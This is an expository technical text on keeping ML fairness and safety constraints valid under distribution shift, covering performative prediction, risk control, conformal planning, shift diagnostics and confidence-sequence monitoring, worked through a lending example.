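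In a simulated lending market with a target gap of 0.05 in true-positive rates, the resulting algorithm, SELLF, had an average gap of 0.03. Four algorithms without access to the missing labels had gaps of 0.30 to 0.41. Fairness reduced profit. From a starting balance of 1,000, SELLF finished with 1,246 and the others with about 1,627. In simulated school admissions, SELLF's gap was 0.12 and no algorithm reached 0.05.

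The theorem's conditions hold "with high probability", but the bound behind them contains an unspecified constant, so a lender can't use it as written to run a test at a chosen δ. SELLF penalises large gaps during training and always returns a policy. It assumes that the rules by which applicants change stay fixed, though Valdrighi and colleagues suggest retraining periodically when they don't.

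## When decisions change the environment

If a lender's decisions discourage or attract applicants, its own model will make its next test set differ from the last one. Reweighting for known proportions and SPIN's forecasts both assume that the model doesn't cause the shift. ELF allows for a decision's effect on the person it concerns, but not on who applies next.

### A rule that changes who applies

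Suppose the lender again wants a false-positive rate of at most 0.20 among women who would repay. Its current model wrongly flags 10% of these women in region 1 and 60% in region 2. Because women hear about the flag rate in region 2, that region's share of these women is 90% minus the flag rate, or 30% under the current model. The overall false-positive rate is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.25, which is above the limit.

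The lender retrains every year. It changes nothing in region 1 and lowers the flag rate in region 2 only as far as needed to reach 0.20 on the latest data, because flagging fewer people also lets through more defaulters. The example assumes unlimited data to exclude sampling error.

| Year | Flag rate in region 2 | Region 2's share in the test data | Overall rate in the test | Region 2's share after deployment | Overall rate after deployment |
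|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.3% | 30.0% | 0.200 | 46.7% | 0.256 |
| 2 | 31.4% | 46.7% | 0.200 | 58.6% | 0.226 |
| 3 | 27.1% | 58.6% | 0.200 | 62.9% | 0.207 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 62.9% | 0.200 | 64.1% | 0.202 |

Every model passes its test and then violates the constraint. The first replacement treats women in region 2 better than the old model did, but the overall rate rises from 25% to 25.6% because many more of them apply. The flag rate eventually settles at 25.5%, where the test and deployment results match.

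Applicants' response to the model can also hide harm. If the lender flagged 80% of the women in region 2, only 10% of female applicants would come from there, and the overall rate of flagging women would be 0.17. The model would satisfy the constraint mainly because the women it treats worst had stopped applying.

A test over a range of mixes would protect the lender here, even without any information about how people respond. Region 2's share can't exceed 90%, and a flag rate of 21.1% or less meets the limit at every mix up to that share. Keeping the rate that low means more defaulters get loans. The protection holds only if the response changes the regional mix and nothing within the regions.

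### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this kind of feedback a general form in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Their central tool is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the population that results from deploying model θ. The map is ε-sensitive if

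W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

for every pair of models, where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance with q = 1. Retraining chooses the model that minimises the average loss on the population the previous model produced. A model is stable if retraining on its own population returns the same model.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how much the population changes with the model, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the model or the data. If two models are a distance d apart, the populations they produce differ by at most εd. This difference changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd, so retraining on the two populations gives models at most (εβ/γ)d apart. When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the two models closer together.

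Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast predicts a jam and fill it when the forecast predicts no jam. Each forecast is then wrong, and retraining switches between the two forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) discusses how such jumps in the distribution map can leave no stable model.

A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest error. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts that an outcome has probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Retraining changes θ to μ + εθ. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, repeated retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, approaching the stable value of 0.267. But the squared error is lowest at θ = 0.4, where the model predicts 90% when X is 1, although the true probability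 is 80%. This exaggeration makes outcomes more predictable, which cuts the mean squared error from 0.179 at the stable value to 0.170. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable model can even have the highest possible loss once people respond to it.

Stability also matters for safety tests, because data collected under a stable model come from the population that the model will continue to meet, so an ordinary test on those data is valid again. The stable model still has to pass the test, since minimising a loss doesn't enforce a constraint. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) defines a solution as the best decision among those that satisfy the constraint in the environment the solution produces. The lender's flag rate of 25.5% fits this definition because it is the highest rate that meets the limit for the applicants it attracts.

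All of this assumes that the distribution map never changes, so a given model must produce the same population whenever the lender deploys it. A recession would violate this assumption, and so would lasting effects of earlier decisions, such as women in region 2 staying away for years because of the old 60% flag rate.

### When past actions leave lasting effects

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* allows for such memory. Its main example is a robot that can walk or run to complete a daily task. Running earns 10 and walking earns 8, but running wears out the motors, which lowers the next day's earnings from both. Because running is better on any single day, a method that treats the decline as external will keep choosing it and make the damage worse.

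In the formal model, the environment in episode i + 1 depends on the environment in episode i and on what the agent did there. The paper's method, OPEN, doesn't try to model the motors. It tracks only the new policy's performance, J(π, i), and assumes that the probabilities

Pr(J(π, i + 1) | J(π, i), policy used in episode i)

follow the same rule in every episode. This is the higher-order stationarity assumption: performance can change, but the way it changes stays fixed. A more general version uses several past values, which lets it describe cycles. The assumption fails if a motor deteriorates without any visible effect until the day it breaks.

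OPEN needs importance weights for two purposes. As in SPIN, one weight estimates how the new policy would have performed in each past episode. But the records show how performance changed after the old policy's actions, and a robot that mostly walked will have worn out slowly. A second weight, ρᵢ, corrects for this. It is the product of the action ratios in episode i, and

E_π[J(π, i + 1) | J(π, i)] = E[ρᵢ · Ĵ(π, i + 1)],

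where the right-hand side averages over data from the old policy in the same environment. Suppose the old policy ran on 20% of days and the new one would run on 80%. Two running days in a row then get a weight of 4 × 4 = 16, and two walking days get 1/16.

The next step is to learn how performance in one episode depends on performance in the one before. Ordinary regression fails here because the estimates of past performance are so noisy, and noise in the explanatory variable flattens the fitted slope. If the noise has three times the variance of the true performance, the slope comes out at a quarter of its correct value, however many episodes there are. OPEN avoids this with a two-stage regression:

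1. Predict each episode's performance from the estimates for earlier episodes. Those estimates are uncorrelated with the current episode's noise, so the predictions are free of it.
2. Use these predictions, in place of the raw estimates, to fit the rule for how performance changes from one episode to the next.

Applying the fitted rule repeatedly gives forecasts for future episodes.

The team tested OPEN on the robot, a car whose engine weakens with use, the diabetes simulator and a fleet of four air ambulances that become slower the more they fly. Each run used 2,000 episodes of data from an old policy to forecast a new policy's performance over the next 200, with 30 runs for each setting. The results appear only in plots. When the environment changed, OPEN's forecasts were generally less biased than Prognosticator's and those of a method that assumed stationarity, even in the diabetes simulation,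 where actions cause none of the change. When the environment changed quickly, OPEN's errors were sometimes large because the weights made its forecasts so variable.

OPEN gives an estimate without a confidence interval. The team proved that, if the relationships are linear, the fitted rule converges to the correct one as data accumulate, but the proof doesn't bound the error after 2,000 episodes. They write that using OPEN as it is in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible". A lender therefore couldn't use OPEN's estimate in place of SPIN's forecast in a safety test.

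### Limiting the effect of each update

A guarantee becomes possible if the user can limit how much each update changes the environment. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, use such a limit to choose a cutoff. In their loan example, the lender approves everyone whose predicted risk is at most 1 − λ, so a higher λ is stricter. Let R(λ) be the expected loss in the population that λ itself produces. The requirement is

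Pr(R(λ̂) ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where λ̂ is the chosen cutoff and τ is the limit on the loss. The lender starts with a cutoff so strict that the loss is zero and then relaxes it in steps. At each step it picks the lowest λ for which

observed loss at λ + sampling margin + b(λ_old − λ) ≤ τ.

The last term on the left allows for people's response to the new cutoff. The number b must exceed the fastest rate at which that response can raise the loss.

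Suppose τ is 0.05, the sampling margin is 0.01, b is 0.1, and the observed loss at each step is 0.1(1 − λ). From a cutoff of 1, at which nobody gets a loan, the lender can move to 0.80, then 0.70, then 0.65, and so on toward 0.60. The allowance for people's response shrinks as the steps get smaller and reaches zero at 0.60, so it slows the lender but barely changes the final cutoff. The method divides δ among the largest possible number of steps, so the guarantee covers every cutoff along the way.

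The true rate of response is usually unknown, and Li and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the problem to choose b. A bank would also have trouble calculating the observed loss at a looser cutoff, because it doesn't know which rejected applicants would have repaid.

### A safety margin around a moving pedestrian

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* uses a similar allowance for a car that must keep its distance from a pedestrian who reacts to it. The planner predicts the pedestrian's path and draws a tube around it. After many runs with the current plan, conformal prediction gives a radius q that should contain the pedestrian's whole path at least 90% of the time. A new plan will change how the pedestrian moves, however. If β limits how far the pedestrian's position can change for each unit of change in the car's controls, the next plan needs a radius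 of

r_new = q + β‖π_new − π_old‖.

The car then has to stay clear of everything in the wider tube. With confidence 1 − δ over the recorded runs, at least 90% of runs under the new plan will be safe. This has the same form as a Seldonian guarantee, where g is the probability of an unsafe run minus 0.10.

The formula is circular because the new plan depends on the radius and the radius depends on the new plan. One solution is to search for the smallest radius that satisfies it. A faster one assumes that the plan changes by at most a fixed amount for each unit of change in the radius. Multiplying that amount by β gives a single number, κ. If κ is below 1 and q is no larger than the old radius, a safe choice is

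r_new = (q + κ · r_old)/(1 + κ).

In a simulation of a quadcopter flying among five others, κ was 0.6 and the starting radius was 8 metres. The first runs gave q = 1.31, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. By the fifth update, the radius was about 1 metre. It settled even though the proof of convergence requires κ to be below 1/3. The team set q to the largest of five separate 90% radii, which protects against each of the other quadcopters with 90% probability but doesn't guarantee 90% for all five together.

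The car simulation shows that the allowance helps maintain coverage while plans are changing. Over 1,000 runs for each plan, the full method's tube contained the pedestrian at the target rate while its radius shrank to about 0.78. A version that recalculated q each time but left out the allowance had almost no coverage in the early updates and recovered only once the plans stopped changing. Two versions that never updated q also ended up with coverage near zero. The quadcopter test is much weaker evidence for the allowance because every method avoided all collisions. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves and reacted little to the change of plan.

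Before the first run, the user must know:

- a starting radius that is large enough to make the first plan safe;
- upper limits on how strongly the car responds to its controls and the pedestrian to the car, which together determine β;
- for the faster formula, an upper limit on how much the plan changes with the radius.

The value of β can be far too cautious because it may grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Over 50 steps, the formula for β includes a factor of 50 if differences in the pedestrian's position never grow by themselves, but 1,164 if they can grow by 10% per step. The user can estimate these limits from data instead, but must then add to δ the probability that the estimate is too low. The method also assumes that only the car's plan changes the pedestrians' behaviour. If the car moves to a city where people cross the road differently, the old value of q no longer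 applies.

### How strong the feedback can be

In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study how much feedback can weaken a guarantee once retraining has reached a stable model. The guarantee is that a set of labels contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Let L be the largest change in the population, measured in total variation, per unit change in the model. If the lender calibrates the sets on fresh data from a model at distance d from the stable one, their coverage at the stable model falls short of the target by at most Ld. With L = 0.5 and d = 0.04, sets calibrated for 90% coverage have at least 88% coverage at the stable model.

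Getting close to the stable model becomes harder as L grows. Suppose a model predicts a probability θ and the true probability after deployment is a + Lθ. The stable prediction is then a/(1 − L), so an error of 1 percentage point in a becomes an error of 2 points at L = 0.5 and 10 points at L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires about 4 times as much data as L = 0, and L = 0.9 requires about 100 times as much. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the coverage in every such environment without using sets that contain every label.

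For a bank that sets a cutoff on scores between 0 and 1, L is the effect of a loan on the probability of repayment times the highest density of scores. If a loan changes that probability by 0.1 and no band of width 0.01 contains more than 3% of applicants, L is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. But L depends on the units of the score, and would be 0.003 if the same bank scored applicants from 0 to 100. The threshold of 1 is meaningful in the proof because the model there is a predicted probability, but a bank can't apply that threshold directly to a score cutoff.

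Mahrous and Di Pietro also used real credit data to simulate applicants who manipulate their features. As manipulation increased, coverage fell well below 90% for sets calibrated on the original data. Retraining and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to 90% but widened the sets. Like the guarantee from conformal risk control, this one averages over draws of the data. It also applies only at the stable point, so it wouldn't have prevented any of the lender's four violations before reaching it.

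## Checking the assumptions before and after deployment

Shifty's guarantee holds only if people within each region stay the same. SPIN's holds only if performance keeps following its past trend, and a certificate over a ball holds only if the radius covers the real shift. US census data give some idea of how realistic such assumptions are.

### What changes between states and years

A model can lose accuracy because the new population has different features, or because people with the same features now have different outcomes. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates the two causes in census and traffic data. Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of populations. Changed outcomes accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs, although the paper's introduction gives the share as 80%. The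 table gives the paper's results for the American Community Survey (ACS).

| Prediction task | Change of population | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share of the drop due to changed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Income | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
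| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Mostly young to mostly older Californians (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% |

If race and sex are among the features, a change in their proportions counts as a change in features. In the four geographic shifts, changes in features explain the smaller share of the drop in accuracy, so changes in race and sex proportions can explain only part of that share. But the 169 pairs were the ones with large drops, so they don't show how common changed outcomes are when accuracy stays about the same.

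Chen and colleagues found that features change between states and labels change over time. Between states, their divergence score was 0.255 for race but only 0.00013 for the label, which was whether a person earned more than $50,000. From 2014 to 2018, the label's score was 0.1 and every feature's was below 0.01. These findings seem to contradict the results above, but the scores measure how much a variable shifts, not how much the shift harms a model. A large change in racial make-up does not reduce accuracy if the model is equally accurate for every race. The two studies also used different tasks and years, and the fixed $50,000 cutoff probably contributed to the label shift, since wages tend to rise with inflation.

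Neither study divides a change in a fairness gap into these parts. The best evidence on fairness is Taturyan and colleagues' test of moving STABLE from California to 11 other states. If only the racial mix differed between states, a classifier's demographic parity gap would be the same in all of them. STABLE's gap averaged about five times its budget, and Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that the real shift didn't exactly follow their model of changing proportions. Some of the excess may be sampling error in states where one group is small.

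Recording the right group can make the assumption more realistic. When Liu, Wang and colleagues added English proficiency as a feature, the drop in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of what had looked like a change in outcomes came from a characteristic missing from the model's features. For Shifty, the choice of T therefore matters as much as the forecast of its proportions.

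### Measuring each part of a shift

Liu, Wang and colleagues used a decomposition developed by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Let P be the old population and Q the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss in each for people with features x. The two losses can be compared only for kinds of people who appear in both populations, so the method defines a shared population S, whose density is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). The total change in loss is then the sum of three terms:

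- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], from the change in features between P and S;
- E_S[R_Q − R_P], from changed outcomes among people with the same features;
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], from the change in features between S and Q.

The user estimates these terms by training a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The user then computes weights from the classifier's predicted probabilities to make each dataset resemble S.

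Replacing the features x with a group label gives the lender a direct check on demographic shift. Suppose the regional mix of women who would repay moves from 70/30 to 40/60, as forecast, but the false-positive rates also rise, from 10% to 12% in region 1 and from 30% to 36% in region 2. The overall rate rises from 0.16 to 0.264. The shared population has a mix of 56/44, and the three terms are 0.028, 0.038 and 0.038. The change in regional mix accounts for 0.066 of the increase, and changes within regions account for the other 0.038.

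For Shifty, it is simpler and more useful to compare the actual new rate with the rate predicted by reweighting the old data. That prediction is 0.22, which is 0.044 too low because of changes within regions. This gap differs slightly from 0.038 because it is calculated with the new regional mix instead of the shared one.

The decomposition can also suggest a remedy. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues trained an employment model on data with too many people aged 25 or under. The loss of accuracy came mainly from the shift in features, and reweighting the training data raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. In another, they trained a model on West Virginia data without education and applied it to Maryland, where its accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. Much of that drop came from changed outcomes, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

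### Checks that need no outcomes

Before anyone repays or defaults, the lender can compare the regional mix of new applicants with the forecast. It can also train a classifier to tell old applicants from new ones within the same region. If the classifier does reliably better than chance on records it wasn't trained on, the applicants within that region have changed and Shifty's assumption is false.

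A change in features may still be harmless. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) therefore tracks changes in how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. In one test, the researchers trained an employment model on Californians in 2014 and applied it to other states and Puerto Rico in 2018. Citizenship was among the main sources of the shift in Puerto Rico, while ancestry was the main source in the other states.

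Unlabelled data can also show that an assumption of label shift is false. If the assumption holds, Asiaee and Aryan's method for estimating a group's new proportion of actual positives should give the same answer for every cutoff on the model's score. Suppose the method gives 40% at one cutoff. If a stricter cutoff has a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 2%, then 21.2% of the group should score above it. If 30% do, the method gives 58% at that cutoff, and the assumption must be wrong.

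The assumption could be wrong even if the cutoffs agree. New applicants could have exactly the same features as before but default twice as often, and no check on unlabelled data would detect the change.

### Checks that use outcomes

Once outcomes arrive, the lender can test whether the relation between features and repayment has changed. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides tests for changes in the features, the labels, the features given the label, and the label given the features. The test statistics are similar enough for users to compare the sizes of the shifts.

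*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) trains two classifiers to tell old records from new ones, one using only the features and the other also using the label. If the second classifier does better, the relation between the features and the label has changed. On three sets of constructed shifts, the method perfectly distinguished changes in this relation from changes in the features.

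The method can still give a false signal if the first classifier is too simple. In one engineered case, only the spread of the features changed. A linear classifier couldn't represent that change, but the label carried the missing information, so the method wrongly reported a change in the relation between features and label. Undertrained classifiers caused the opposite error in the experiments, making real changes look smaller.

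An overall test can also miss a change that affects only some people. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues first search for any subgroup for which the model's performance has fallen unacceptably, then for the variables that explain the fall.

### Why passing a test proves little

Most of these tests take as their null hypothesis that nothing has changed, and reject it only if the data strongly contradict it. With little data, they will usually pass even if something has changed.

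The candidate that flags 10% of women in region 1 and 18% in region 2 should have an overall rate of 0.148 when 60% of women are in region 2. If the rate in region 2 has risen to 28%, the overall rate is 0.208 and the model violates the constraint. To check for such a change, the lender compares the original 300 women from region 2 with 100 new ones, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The test detects a change only if the observed rate rises by at least about 7.7 percentage points. The true rise is 10 points, but the standard error of the difference is 5 points, so the test has a power of 68% and misses the violation about one time in three. Raising the power to 95% would require about 520 new women from region 2.

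The lender can make better use of the new outcomes by running another safety test, which the model passes only if the data show with high confidence that it meets the constraint. Suppose 100 new women from each region have repaid, and the flag rates are still 10% and 18%. With the new regional mix, the estimated overall rate is 0.148 and the upper bound is about 0.191, so the model passes. If there were too little data to settle the question, the model would fail this test but would probably pass a test for change.

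Tests of a trend have even less power to detect the errors that matter. Suppose SPIN fits a straight line to 24 monthly estimates with a noise standard deviation of 1, but true performance bends slightly downward. The curve stays within 0.42 of the line over those 24 months but falls 2.5 below it a year later. A standard test for curvature at the 5% level would detect the bend only about 17% of the time. The lender can also hold out the last few months, forecast them from the earlier ones and compare the forecasts with the actual estimates. This checks the forecasting method on real data, but only for trends that have already happened.

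High-confidence tests of language models can depend on the same kind of assumption. Hamm and Zhang's margin for systems that repeatedly rewrite their prompts assumes that test items come from an unchanging source. Suppose a model fails on 1% of ordinary requests and 20% of a rare kind. Its overall failure rate is about 1.4% when the rare kind makes up 2% of requests, but about 3.9% when it makes up 15%. A test on the original 2% mix would not bound the 3.9% rate.

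### Monitoring with confidence sequences

After deployment, the lender can track the false-positive rate and stop using the model if the rate is too high. An ordinary confidence bound is unsuitable for this because its error probability applies to one look at a sample of a size fixed in advance. Checking the bound after every new outcome makes a false alarm more likely. Dividing δ among the looks limits the overall chance of a false alarm, but the test quickly loses power. If the share for look i is proportional to 1/i², as in one standard correction, the twelfth look gets only about 0.0002 when the total δ is 0.05.

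A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, however often the user looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use one to raise an alarm when

L_t > U_S + ε.

Here L_t is the lower bound on the model's error after t deployed cases, U_S is an upper bound on its error in the old population, and ε is the increase the user will tolerate. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' failure probabilities. For a fixed limit such as 0.20, the lender needs no bound for the old population and can raise an alarm when L_t > 0.20.

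The simplest version of L_t extends Hoeffding's inequality. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the model wrongly flagged the i-th woman who repaid and 0 otherwise, let μ be the true false-positive rate, and choose positive weights λᵢ in advance. Define

W_t = exp(Σᵢ λᵢ(Zᵢ − μ) − Σᵢ λᵢ²/8).

W_t starts at 1, and its expected value never rises from one case to the next. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who can't win on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Taking logarithms and solving for μ gives

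L_t = (Σᵢ λᵢZᵢ)/(Σᵢ λᵢ) − (ln(1/δ) + Σᵢ λᵢ²/8)/(Σᵢ λᵢ).

Podkopaev and Ramdas set λᵢ to √(8 ln(1/δ)/(i ln(i + 1))), capped at 1. With δ = 0.05, the margin after 1,000 women is 0.057, compared with 0.039 for a single test planned in advance. The margin is larger because it has to hold whenever someone checks the results.

The lender example assumes that a flag leads to a smaller loan instead of a rejection, so the lender eventually learns whether each woman repays. If it rejected everyone it flagged, it would never observe a false positive. The table shows when the alarm would sound if the observed rate matched the true rate.

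| False-positive rate after deployment | Women who repaid before the alarm | Wrongful flags beyond what the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 13,800 | 276 |
| 0.25 | 1,370 | 69 |
| 0.30 | 230 | 23 |

Large violations trigger an alarm quickly, but a small one can go undetected for years. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, bounds that adapt to the variance of the data raised alarms sooner than Hoeffding's. They also tested their method on distorted images of handwritten digits, tolerating an increase in error of 10 percentage points. Only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it arguably looks like the mildest distortion to a person.

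### Late outcomes and gradual drift

Delayed outcomes allow more harm before a true alarm, though they don't make false alarms more likely. Suppose 100 women who will repay apply each month, the false-positive rate is 0.25 from the start, and each outcome takes a year to arrive. The alarm needs 1,370 outcomes, which come from the first 14 months of decisions, so it sounds after about 26 months. By then, the model has wrongly flagged about 130 more women than the limit allows, nearly twice the excess with immediate outcomes.

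The lender should also wait until all of a month's loans have matured before adding any of them to the estimate. Women who repay early may differ from those who take the full year, so adding outcomes as they arrive could bias the estimate.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) addresses the case where no outcomes are available. Any method for this case needs a substitute for the model's unknown errors, and that substitute could become wrong if the way outcomes depend on features changes.

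When the rate drifts, the simple formula bounds an average that gives early cases more weight. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead bound the plain average of the error since deployment. Their bound remains valid under drift, but after a long period of low error, the average can be slow to reflect a recent rise. If the false-positive rate is 0.16 for the first 2,000 women and then jumps to 0.25, the average doesn't pass 0.20 until the model has classified another 1,600.

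The lender can avoid this by starting a new test every month and acting on the first alarm from any of them. The chance of ever having a false alarm is then no longer limited, but the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ months, or 20 months for δ = 0.05 and 100 months for δ = 0.01. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another way to detect changes, whose expected delay is shorter for larger increases in error.

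### What monitoring cannot replace

The guarantee before deployment limits the chance that the lender ever uses a model that violates the constraint, whereas monitoring limits only the chance of a false alarm. Monitoring can detect a violation only after the model has wrongly flagged people. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the model meets the constraint, since a model with a false-positive rate of 0.22 could make thousands of decisions without triggering one.

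The lender can get positive evidence from an upper confidence sequence. With an observed rate of 0.148, the upper bound falls below 0.20 after about 1,240 women. This shows that the model has met the limit so far, but next month's applicants may be different.

Using the model for only a small share of applicants at first reduces the harm while the lender waits for outcomes. If the lender uses it for one applicant in ten, then in the first year it judges 120 women who would repay, instead of 1,200. However, the lender gathers evidence ten times more slowly, so the population has more time to change before the lender has enough.
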